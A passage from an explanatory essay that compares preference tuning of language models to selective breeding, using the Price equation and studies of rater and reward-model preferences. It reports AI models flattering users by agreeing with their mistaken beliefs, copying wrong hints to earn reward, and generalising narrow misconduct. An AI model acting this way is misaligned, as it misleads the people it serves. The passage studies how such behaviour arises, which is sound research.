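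Even the direction of change can depend on the pressure. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. The corrections all score 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is charming enough to score 5. Agreement then has the lower average reward, and its share falls from 50% to 49% at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1 the few charming answers have multiplied so much that agreement reaches 85%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that such reversals are possible, and give an exact formula for the total change at any pressure:

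$$\bar z_\lambda - \bar z_0 = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(z,\, e^{\lambda r})}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Here the covariance is among the reference model's answers. For small λ it reduces to λ times the covariance with the reward itself.

### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues compared the Price equation with the measured course of training in three settings. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function doesn't explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common. All three settings used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a simplified form of it. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above their group's average more likely.

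The simplest setting used a table instead of a language model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, all equally probable at the start. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and some also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The experimenters could make the trait more common among good answers, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common in the first case and less common in the second, although the rewards were the same throughout. The table was small enough for them to calculate the covariance exactly, and adding it up step by step reproduced the trait's changes from start to finish. When they instead estimated the covariance from samples, as one must with a real model, the final error was at most about 0.005 with at least 64 samples per step.

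The next experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control group, each prompt included a hint like "Another person suggested D." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the hint.

The experimenters measured how much the model deferred to hints by asking it each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They compared how often it chose a wrong option when the hint recommended that option with how often it did so when the hint recommended another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

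After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, hardly responded to wrong hints. Averaged over three runs per condition, the total change estimated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change.

The traits in the third experiment were features of the model's internal activity. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. They applied it to one layer in the middle of a two-billion-parameter model and chose 15 of the 32,768 features it produced. Before training, five of these were the most strongly associated with correct answers to school mathematics problems, five were the most strongly associated with wrong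 answers, and five had almost no association with either. They then trained the model for 20 steps with a reward for correct answers.

The score of an internal feature can change even for a fixed text, because training alters the network that reads the text. To prevent this, training was limited to the layers above the measured layer, which made the transmission term zero by construction. Features associated with correct answers generally rose, and those associated with wrong answers generally fell. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, though accuracy kept improving afterward. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where perfect agreement would give a slope of 1. Both figures exclude the five controls and cover only the ten features associated with reward.

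When the experimenters repeated the run with all layers trainable, the transmission term was on average 55% as large as the measured change for the five features associated with correct answers, compared with 2% for the five associated with wrong answers. One feature's average fell over the first three steps even though selection favoured it. Texts that activated the feature had become more common, which raised its average by about 0.10, but the same text now activated it less, which lowered the average by about 0.15.

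### How much do these experiments test?

The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the Price equation is true of any training step, even a disastrous one. Its derivation uses only the definitions of an average and a ratio. The estimates also use the updated model's probabilities, so they account for the change after it has happened rather than predict it.

Biologists have argued for years about the value of such an identity. Frank (2012) reviews the dispute in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Critics including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen called the equation a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the other team. Frank had used the word "tautology" himself, but not as a criticism. He thinks that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same thing in another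 form, which is worthwhile if it reveals something. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) extends the equation to a wide range of learning algorithms and again says that the resulting law is "not an empirical hypothesis".

A correlation of 0.98 does show that the sampling works. This wasn't guaranteed, because the probability of a long text can change by a large factor in a few steps, and a handful of texts can then dominate the estimate. Over the first three steps of the run with all layers trainable, 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. (Fresh measurements later confirmed the opposing effects on the feature that went down.)

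The sign of a feature's correlation with reward before training usually matched the direction in which the feature changed during training. This result is more informative because the identity, which concerns ω and not the reward, doesn't imply it. The match failed for the feature whose transmission term outweighed selection.

Copying in the hint experiment is hard to call a side effect of selecting for something else, because copying itself earned the reward in training. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles a guesser's score. The model could write at most 16 tokens, too few to work through the sum, and copying was probably its easiest way to earn reward. Copying appeared only when hints were right more often than a guess.

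Training never rewarded the model for following a wrong hint. But the model learned to copy hints without telling right ones from wrong ones, so it followed both. In that narrower sense, the result is a correlated response.

The paper's opening example has a similar problem. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long, and Soubki and colleagues present the tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, males whose tails a researcher had lengthened had more mating success, so the females were evidently selecting on the tail. Of the three settings, only the table clearly has a trait with no effect of its own on reward, and the experimenters built it that way.

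The language models in these experiments were also small, and the rewards were verifiable. Human preferences played no part.

Shapira and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, come closer to preference tuning. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, much as a breeder keeps the best animal in each litter. As the number of answers to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

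This result is partly built in, because choosing by score favours whichever kind of answer scores higher. But the researchers sorted the prompts using responses from a different model, so the reward model's tendencies at least carried over from one model's answers to another's. The test also shows that the effect can go in either direction under the same reward model, depending on the prompt, which an average over all prompts could hide.

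Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that involved actual predictions, on a much larger model with 501 billion parameters. The company's researchers used a replicator-type equation from population genetics. Before reinforcement learning, they used a few dozen groups of scored answers to measure how common a behaviour was and how much better it scored than the alternatives. They fitted one constant, for the speed of learning, on a single completed run and reused it for the others.

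Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the components of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions that used only the best score the starting model could reach in several attempts correlated at 0.46. According to Reflection AI, the equation also predicted whether different reward functions would make a misbehaviour more or less common, and the company used it to reduce unnecessary formatting. However, the 0.79 is for gains in the reward, which training aims to increase. The report gives no comparable figure for behaviours that training did not target.

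Actual training doesn't quite follow the ideal formula either. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call the formula a "simplifying assumption", even though it is the unique solution of the KL-penalised problem. Real runs stop before the optimum, and a network can't adjust the probability of each answer independently.

How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on the training algorithm. Under the ideal formula, the log-odds of approval in the four-answer example rise steadily with λ, however common approved answers already are. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO without a KL penalty and found an additional factor of p(1−p) in this rate, where p is the share of bad answers. Reflection AI's equation contains the same factor for the share of answers that show a behaviour. With the same reward advantage, a behaviour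 found in 1% of answers therefore gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them.

The difference also affects variety. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, if several answers are equally good, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. If each kind of answer in the example counts as a single option, approved conventional answers would displace approved unusual ones, and the floor of 0.20 would disappear.

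### Where breeding and training differ

The closest correspondences are these:

| Breeding | Preference tuning |
|---|---|
| An animal | An answer to a prompt |
| Relative fitness | ω, the ratio of new to old probability |
| Strictness of selection | Selection pressure, λ |
| Heritability, between 0 and 1 | 1 for every answer-level trait |
| Genetic covariance between traits | Covariance between traits across the model's answers |

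A language model is simpler than the invented hens in one respect, because its answers have only one set of covariances, the observed ones. At low selection pressure, Lande's equation holds for answers with these covariances in place of the genetic ones. In the hens, the observed covariance between egg number and egg weight was slightly positive, but selection made the eggs lighter because the genetic covariance was negative. If the observed covariances had determined the hens' response, the same selection on egg number would have made the eggs 0.1 heavier instead of 0.2 lighter. A developer can measure the covariances of a model's answers before tuning starts by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them.

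Shared parameters make a language model harder to understand than a breeding population. A breeder can cull one animal without changing the others, because each has its own genome. A language model uses a single set of parameters to produce every answer to every prompt, so a reward for one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that no rater has seen. The covariance rule treats each prompt separately and leaves out these effects. The Price equation includes them, because ω records every change in probability, but it doesn't explain where they came from.

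Frank's derivation partly connects the two cases. Early on, he considers a population of alternative parameter settings, and the covariances among them determine how far selection can move the average in each direction. When he then shrinks the population towards a single setting, the covariances vanish, and another measure of the local geometry, which depends on the learning algorithm, has to replace them. The mathematical form stays the same, but the network has no ready-made equivalent of a breeder's covariance table for genomes.

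New variation also arises differently. Breeders depend on mutation, and on recombination to bring together useful variants from different animals. Together these can eventually produce animals unlike any in the founding herd. The ideal formula only reweights answers that the reference model already gives. Rad and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can't amplify a solution that starts with zero probability. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, but a text that is never sampled never earns a reward. Changes to the parameters can still make such a text more likely indirectly, for instance if it shares phrases or methods with rewarded answers.

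These differences bear on an argument about AI risk in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training to natural selection, which shaped humans for reproduction yet produced people who use contraception. Selective breeding is arguably a better comparison, because developers choose the texts and tasks a model meets as well as what earns a reward, much as people controlled both the surroundings of early dogs and which dogs bred. People wanted dogs that behaved well around humans, and mostly got them. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how a trained model behaves in the situations developers prepared it for than whether it pursues reward everywhere.

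The breeding comparison has limits. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear and can then only accept or reject whole animals. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, calculates which direction to change each parameter to improve the result. This should make unwanted behaviour easier to remove from a model than from animals, at least when the reward penalises it.

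The standard methods reward an answer as a whole, so finer control over parameters doesn't separate the traits within it. The reward reinforces a needless hedge in a winning answer as much as the facts around it. Language models can also represent ideas such as "what the user wants", which a dog's genome can't, and training can tie behaviour to those ideas. This may help developers instil good behaviour broadly, but it can also spread bad behaviour. Training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated situations, which has no close parallel in breeding.

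## What do human raters and reward models select for?

By the covariance rule, how preference tuning changes a trait depends on which answers earn reward, and the reward comes from raters' choices. Several research groups have therefore looked for patterns in large collections of these choices, mostly with a regression like the one Lande and Arnold proposed for animals.

### Estimating the weights behind a choice

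If the reward is a weighted sum of features that a researcher can score, such as length or hedging, the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers A and B becomes

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j \beta_j (x_{A,j}-x_{B,j})}}$$

where $x_{A,j}$ is answer A's score on feature j. Logistic regression finds the weights β that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Each weight is the counterpart of a selection gradient, because it measures a feature's effect on the odds of winning with the other measured features held constant.

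The method has the same weakness as the finch regression, because an unmeasured feature can make a measured one look as if it were selected for or against. Suppose raters compare a hedged answer with a plain one in each of 100 pairs, and care only about accuracy. In 40 pairs only the plain answer is right, in 10 only the hedged one is, and in 50 the two are equally accurate. If raters pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time and choose at random when the two are equally accurate, hedged answers win 4 + 9 + 25 = 38 comparisons. A regression on hedging alone gives hedging a weight of −0.49, as if raters disliked it. When the regression also includes accuracy, the weight on hedging is zero.

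*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used an early regression of this kind to look for the origins of sycophancy. The data were 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. The regression predicted choices in new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers. The researchers scored agreement with stated and implied views separately, but reported only the combined effect because the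 regression could not reliably distinguish the two.

A positive weight did not reliably lead to more sycophancy. Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem during reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, this kind of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

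Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

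The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. It therefore seems to be mainly Chatbot Arena's voters who reward flattery of mistaken users. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims could learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

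### Finding features without choosing them first

Sharma and colleagues picked their 23 features in advance, so they could only find preferences they had already thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm find the features. They call a preference for a feature measurable in a dataset if the two answers in a pair sometimes differ on that feature, and expressed if the feature also predicts which answer raters chose. If both answers in every pair hedge, for example, raters can't select for or against hedging.

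The preferences a dataset can measure depend on how its answers were produced. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, took its answers from 21 models, which differ in style, tone and willingness to engage with topics such as abortion. Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instruction but asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers have a fairly uniform style and differ more in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

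To find the features, Movva and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Soubki and colleagues applied to a model's internal activity, then described each difference with 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs with high values and proposed a description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept a description only if a second model's scores for it on 300 other pairs correlated significantly with the feature.

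Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate each feature's effect on raters' choices, controlling for the difference in word count between the two answers. They converted the result into a change in win rate, the predicted chance that raters prefer the answer. Each regression included only one feature, so it controlled for length but not for the other features. This makes the results less like selection gradients than Sharma and colleagues' weights are.

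The study covered seven datasets: HH-RLHF, LMArena, Community Alignment, PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for Tulu 3. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness might dominate the choices on those questions.

The measure of predictive accuracy was AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair that answer A won above a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

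Results varied widely between the datasets behind this average. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in LMArena, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss most of what makes choices in HH-RLHF predictable, so unmeasured differences could easily distort the effects estimated there.

The following effects bear most directly on caution, refusals and variety:

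| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
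| Community Alignment | Recommends off-the-beaten-path options | −7 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

The uncertainty feature in HH-RLHF covers both hedged answers, such as "I think it was 1912, but I'm not certain", and non-answers, such as "I'm not sure what you mean", which a developer would want to keep separate. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest matching feature was about deflecting a question by expressing confusion or a lack of knowledge. Raters may therefore have disliked non-answers but had little objection to hedged answers. A reward model could still learn to penalise both, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

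The sustainability result probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice, rather than hostility to environmentalism. The regression did not measure relevance. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand for the sake of sustainability. Most of Community Alignment's annotators (75%) also described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. If a reward model learns to penalise sustainability itself, the penalty will also apply to questions about recycling. The smaller effect for off-the-beaten-path suggestions may have a similar cause, so it is weak evidence that raters dislike originality.

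### Approval is not one pressure

HH-RLHF and LMArena select in opposite directions on refusals. The crowd workers behind HH-RLHF tended to reject answers that complied with violent or illegal requests, whereas LMArena's visitors penalised refusing more than any other feature. Many of the refusals they penalised were correct, and the winning answer was often toxic or sexual. They vote on answers to their own requests, so a visitor who asks for something toxic has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal.

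Movva and colleagues compared other features across datasets by having a language model score the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Redditors preferred answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred answers that didn't. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, but PRISM's raters disliked it, which was the largest effect in that dataset.

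"Human approval" is therefore too vague a description of what selects a model's traits. Two developers could both tune on human preferences, with the same algorithm and KL penalty, and shift their models in opposite directions. Many developers mix datasets, so opposing preferences may partly cancel or combine unpredictably.

Raters within one dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs lost heavily to bulleted lists (a change in win rate of −48 points), yet an estimated 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices would push answers towards lists for those annotators too.

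Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of overruling the raters. They trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. They then swapped the winning and losing answers in the 1,000 pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest and trained the reward model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss in other areas such as mathematics.

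This experiment is stronger evidence than the regressions because the researchers changed the choices and measured the effect on the reward. It also shows that a developer can reverse a preference without collecting new data. However, the researchers did not tune a language model with the corrected reward.

### Do reward models share the raters' preferences?

A reward model can learn something different from what raters wanted, particularly when features usually occur together. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing one feature of an answer (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while trying to keep the rest the same. A language model rewrote each answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other, so both versions carried any traces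 that rewriting leaves.

The researchers made such pairs for 100 questions per feature and had three people judge each pair. They compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data. People chose the padded version of an answer 33.7% of the time, and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across all five features, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of pairs. (The paper calls this "miscalibration", but it doesn't involve a model's confidence.) On average, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

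Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models magnify subtle patterns in their training data. This explanation fits jargon fairly well. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany expertise, which raters value, but the rewritten answers had the jargon without the expertise. People clearly disliked the jargon in those answers, while the reward models showed nearly no preference either way. The explanation fits length less well, because length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter answer.

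The reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophantic answers slightly less, so they did not exaggerate every preference. Three general-purpose language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. Replacing human raters with model judges can therefore create a selection pressure that the humans would not have exerted.

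To correct this, the researchers trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall performance on a standard benchmark barely changed. The improvement was clear only for jargon, where disagreement fell by about 17 points, and vagueness, where it fell by about 23. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, but with about 100 pairs per feature, these increases could be due to chance.

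### A preference for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust what is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour typical text, which would narrow a model's range wherever many answers are equally good. They measure how typical an answer is by the average log-probability that a base model assigns to its tokens, and write the reward as

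$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

where r_true is the answer's actual usefulness and ε is noise. A positive α means that raters reward typicality in itself.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating when its advantage in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

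Two correct answers can still differ in quality, and the clearer, better organised one may be both more helpful and easier to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of model judges, notes that improbable text is often defective and that any test of a preference for novelty must hold value fixed. The HelpSteer comparison does this only partly, so the true α could be considerably smaller. Zhang and colleagues also found that five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer in 52–62% of pairs from four datasets. That check did not control for quality, and the ratings in one dataset came from GPT-4.

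If raters do have this bias, model judges may share it. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that post-training barely changes how much a model prefers predictable writing when judging, even though it makes the model's own writing more predictable.

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a way to recover variety without retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The most typical reply to this request is a varied set, whereas one particular joke can be the most typical reply to a request for a single joke.

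In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The researchers scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how dissimilar the embeddings of a model's answers were. The average score rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. But asking for five answers without probabilities already raised the scores to 18.3 and 58.8, so the list alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain for poems and nearly nine-tenths for jokes. Human raters did find stories more varied when the prompt asked for probabilities. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, stories scored 2.74 with the ordinary prompt, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which tested how many different valid answers models could list, found that the method did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse.

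The method restores only some of the lost variety. With ordinary prompts, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model had a diversity score of 22.5 before any post-training and 5.3 after DPO. Asking the DPO model for probabilities raised its score to about 15, recovering a little over half of the loss. Longer lists bring more variety but lower quality, and smaller models gain less. The recovery shows that the tuned model can still produce many of the less typical answers. It isn't evidence that raters' taste for familiar text made those answers rare, because the prompt could work equally well if the cause were something else.

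## Why might preference tuning narrow the range of answers?

A taste for familiar text is one possible reason why tuned models give fewer kinds of answer, but the range could also narrow without it, in ways that the theory of correlated responses doesn't cover. That theory predicts how a trait's average changes, which can happen without any loss of variety. If raters like brevity, for example, every answer could become 50 words shorter while the lengths stay as spread out as before. Explaining a loss of diversity requires a theory of how selection affects variation.

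### Variation in a selected flock

Suppose a breeder measures a trait that follows a bell curve and keeps the top half of her flock. The animals she keeps average 0.8 standard deviations above the whole flock. They also differ less from one another, because none of them comes from the lower half. Their variance is 1 − k times the original, where

$$k = i(i-x)$$

Here i is the selection differential and x is the cut-off, both in standard deviations from the flock's mean. When the top half is kept, i is 0.80 and x is 0, so k is 0.64 and 36% of the variance remains. Keeping only the top 5% leaves about 14%.

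Traits that the breeder ignores also lose variance if they are correlated with the selected one. A trait with a correlation of r keeps 1 − kr² of its variance, where k is the fraction that the selected trait loses. In this case, a trait with a correlation of 0.5 keeps 84%. Its average moves half as far as that of the selected trait, but it loses only a quarter as much variance. Moderately correlated traits therefore share more of the selected trait's shift in average than of its loss of variance.

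Part of the loss passes to the next generation through the Bulmer effect. Animals can reach the same high score with different combinations of gene variants, so selected parents with a good variant of one gene are slightly less likely to have a good variant of another. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* illustrates this with two genes and four equally common types of animal: ab, aB, Ab and AB, where each capital letter adds one point to the trait. If selection makes AB 40% more common and ab 40% less common, 60% of the selected animals have A and 60% have B. If the two variants were independent, 36% of the animals would have both, but only 35% do. This shortfall, called negative linkage disequilibrium, makes the animals' total scores more alike, although no variant has disappeared. The same review reports that the Bulmer effect had removed about 13% of the genetic variance in milk yield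 among females in the records of one breed of dairy sheep.

Inheritance also restores some variation, because each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so even full siblings differ. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, calculated that when a breeder keeps the top 5% on breeding values estimated from DNA, the variance of those estimates settles at 54% of its original level within a few generations. Progress per generation is then 27% slower than at the start. Over longer periods, gene variants do disappear. In the simulations of *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, selection on such estimates usually left less than a quarter of the genetic variance after 50 generations.

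Training has no process like inheritance that renews the variety of a model's answers. Preference tuning also has no fixed cut-off for selection, which can change how it affects that variety.

### How fast entropy changes

Entropy, the average of −log p(y), measures the variety of a model's answers. Under the ideal trade-off between reward and KL penalty, log p(y) changes with the selection pressure λ at the rate r(y) − r̄, so p(y) changes at the rate p(y)[r(y) − r̄]. Differentiating the entropy H gives

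$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda} = -\sum_y p_\lambda(y)\,[r(y)-\bar r_\lambda]\,\log p_\lambda(y) = -\text{Cov}_\lambda(\log p_\lambda,\, r)$$

Entropy falls if probable answers tend to score better than improbable ones. (This is the selection term in the Price equation. The transmission term for entropy is minus the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old, which is negligible for a small enough step.) *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves the general version, which replaces each answer's reward with the actual rate of change of its log-probability.

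The ideal formula also gives log p_λ(y) as log p_ref(y) + λr(y) − log Z(λ). Since log Z(λ) is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect the covariance, which leaves

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda} = -\text{Cov}_\lambda(\log p_{\text{ref}},\, r)\;-\;\lambda\,\text{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

with both quantities taken over the answers of the model as tuned so far.

The covariance with log p_ref, or typicality term, reduces entropy when answers that were already likely under the reference model tend to get higher rewards. This could happen because raters like familiar text, or because typical answers have some other merit, such as fewer mistakes. The pressure term, λVar(r), reduces entropy whenever answers differ in reward, regardless of which ones raters prefer, so it represents the effect of strong selection itself.

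The four kinds of answer from the earlier example show how the two terms compare. Approved answers earned 1 and rejected ones 0, and conventional answers were approved more often. The last column converts entropy into the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy.

| Selection pressure (λ) | Typicality term | Pressure term | Entropy | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
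| 0 | −0.043 | 0 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 1 | −0.034 | −0.197 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| 2 | −0.018 | −0.210 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −0.001 | −0.033 | 0.54 | 1.7 |

At the start, only the typicality term contributes. By λ = 1, the pressure term is almost six times as large. Both terms then shrink as rewards become more equal.

The typicality term can also increase entropy if raters reward rare answers. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives that rewarding a single token raises entropy if the token's probability is below e^(−H) and lowers it if the probability is above. The same algebra applies to whole answers. In the table's example, the threshold starts at 0.28 and the approved unusual answers start at 0.10, so rewarding only those answers would at first increase entropy.

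Most of the samples that earn a reward are common ones, because the model produces them more often. This may explain a result in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Entropy collapsed most severely when the researchers trained only on tokens from answers that scored at or above average, and it stayed high when they trained only on tokens from answers that scored at or below average.

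### An average that moves while the spread stays the same

Even strong selection can leave the spread of a model's answers unchanged, although the pressure term is never positive. This happens when a trait follows a bell curve and the reward is a straight-line function of that trait, because multiplying a bell curve by an exponential function produces another bell curve with the same width. Suppose a model's answer lengths average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and each extra word earns 0.01 points. The average length is 225 words at λ = 1 and 300 at λ = 4, but the standard deviation is still 50.

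Selection for length favours answers that were rare in the reference model, so in this case the typicality term adds exactly as much entropy as the pressure term removes. The reward shrinks the lower tail of the curve and enlarges the upper tail to match, whereas a breeder's cut-off removes the lower half.

The cancellation depends on the reward continuing to rise with length and on longer answers always being available. If answers could not exceed 300 words, their lengths would cluster near that limit. They would also cluster around an ideal length if the reward fell with the square of the distance from it. Negm and Veller (2026), in *The effect of long-range linkage disequilibrium on allele-frequency dynamics under stabilizing selection*, use the equivalent fitness function for natural selection that favours intermediate values. If an answer 50 words from the ideal lost half a point of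 reward, λ = 3 would halve the standard deviation of the lengths to 25 words.

Raters' preferences probably have such an optimum for many traits. Few people want answers that are as long, as warm or as detailed as possible, so we should expect some narrowing even in traits whose average is already right. But training doesn't always narrow the range of answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that one model's reinforcement learning stage made its answers more varied in meaning on most tasks.

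### How a small preference becomes a near-certainty

When a finite set of answers has one best answer, the range of answers eventually narrows, and the practical question is how soon. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model gives only the best answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is a distribution over answers, which they saw as the reason tuned models keep much of their fluency and diversity.

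GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what that distribution looks like at the penalties developers use. For any two answers, the ideal formula gives

$$\log\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\tau}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher. With the KL strength τ at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the optimal model is e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other, so in practice it gives only that one.

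An intermediate τ can make two good answers about equally likely, but only within a narrow range. In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gives the lower-scoring answer about 6.7 times as often. The two answers are equally likely when τ is about 0.13. The lower-scoring answer is more likely at 0.15, and the higher-scoring one is more likely at 0.10. At 0.01, the higher-scoring answer would be about ten billion times as likely.

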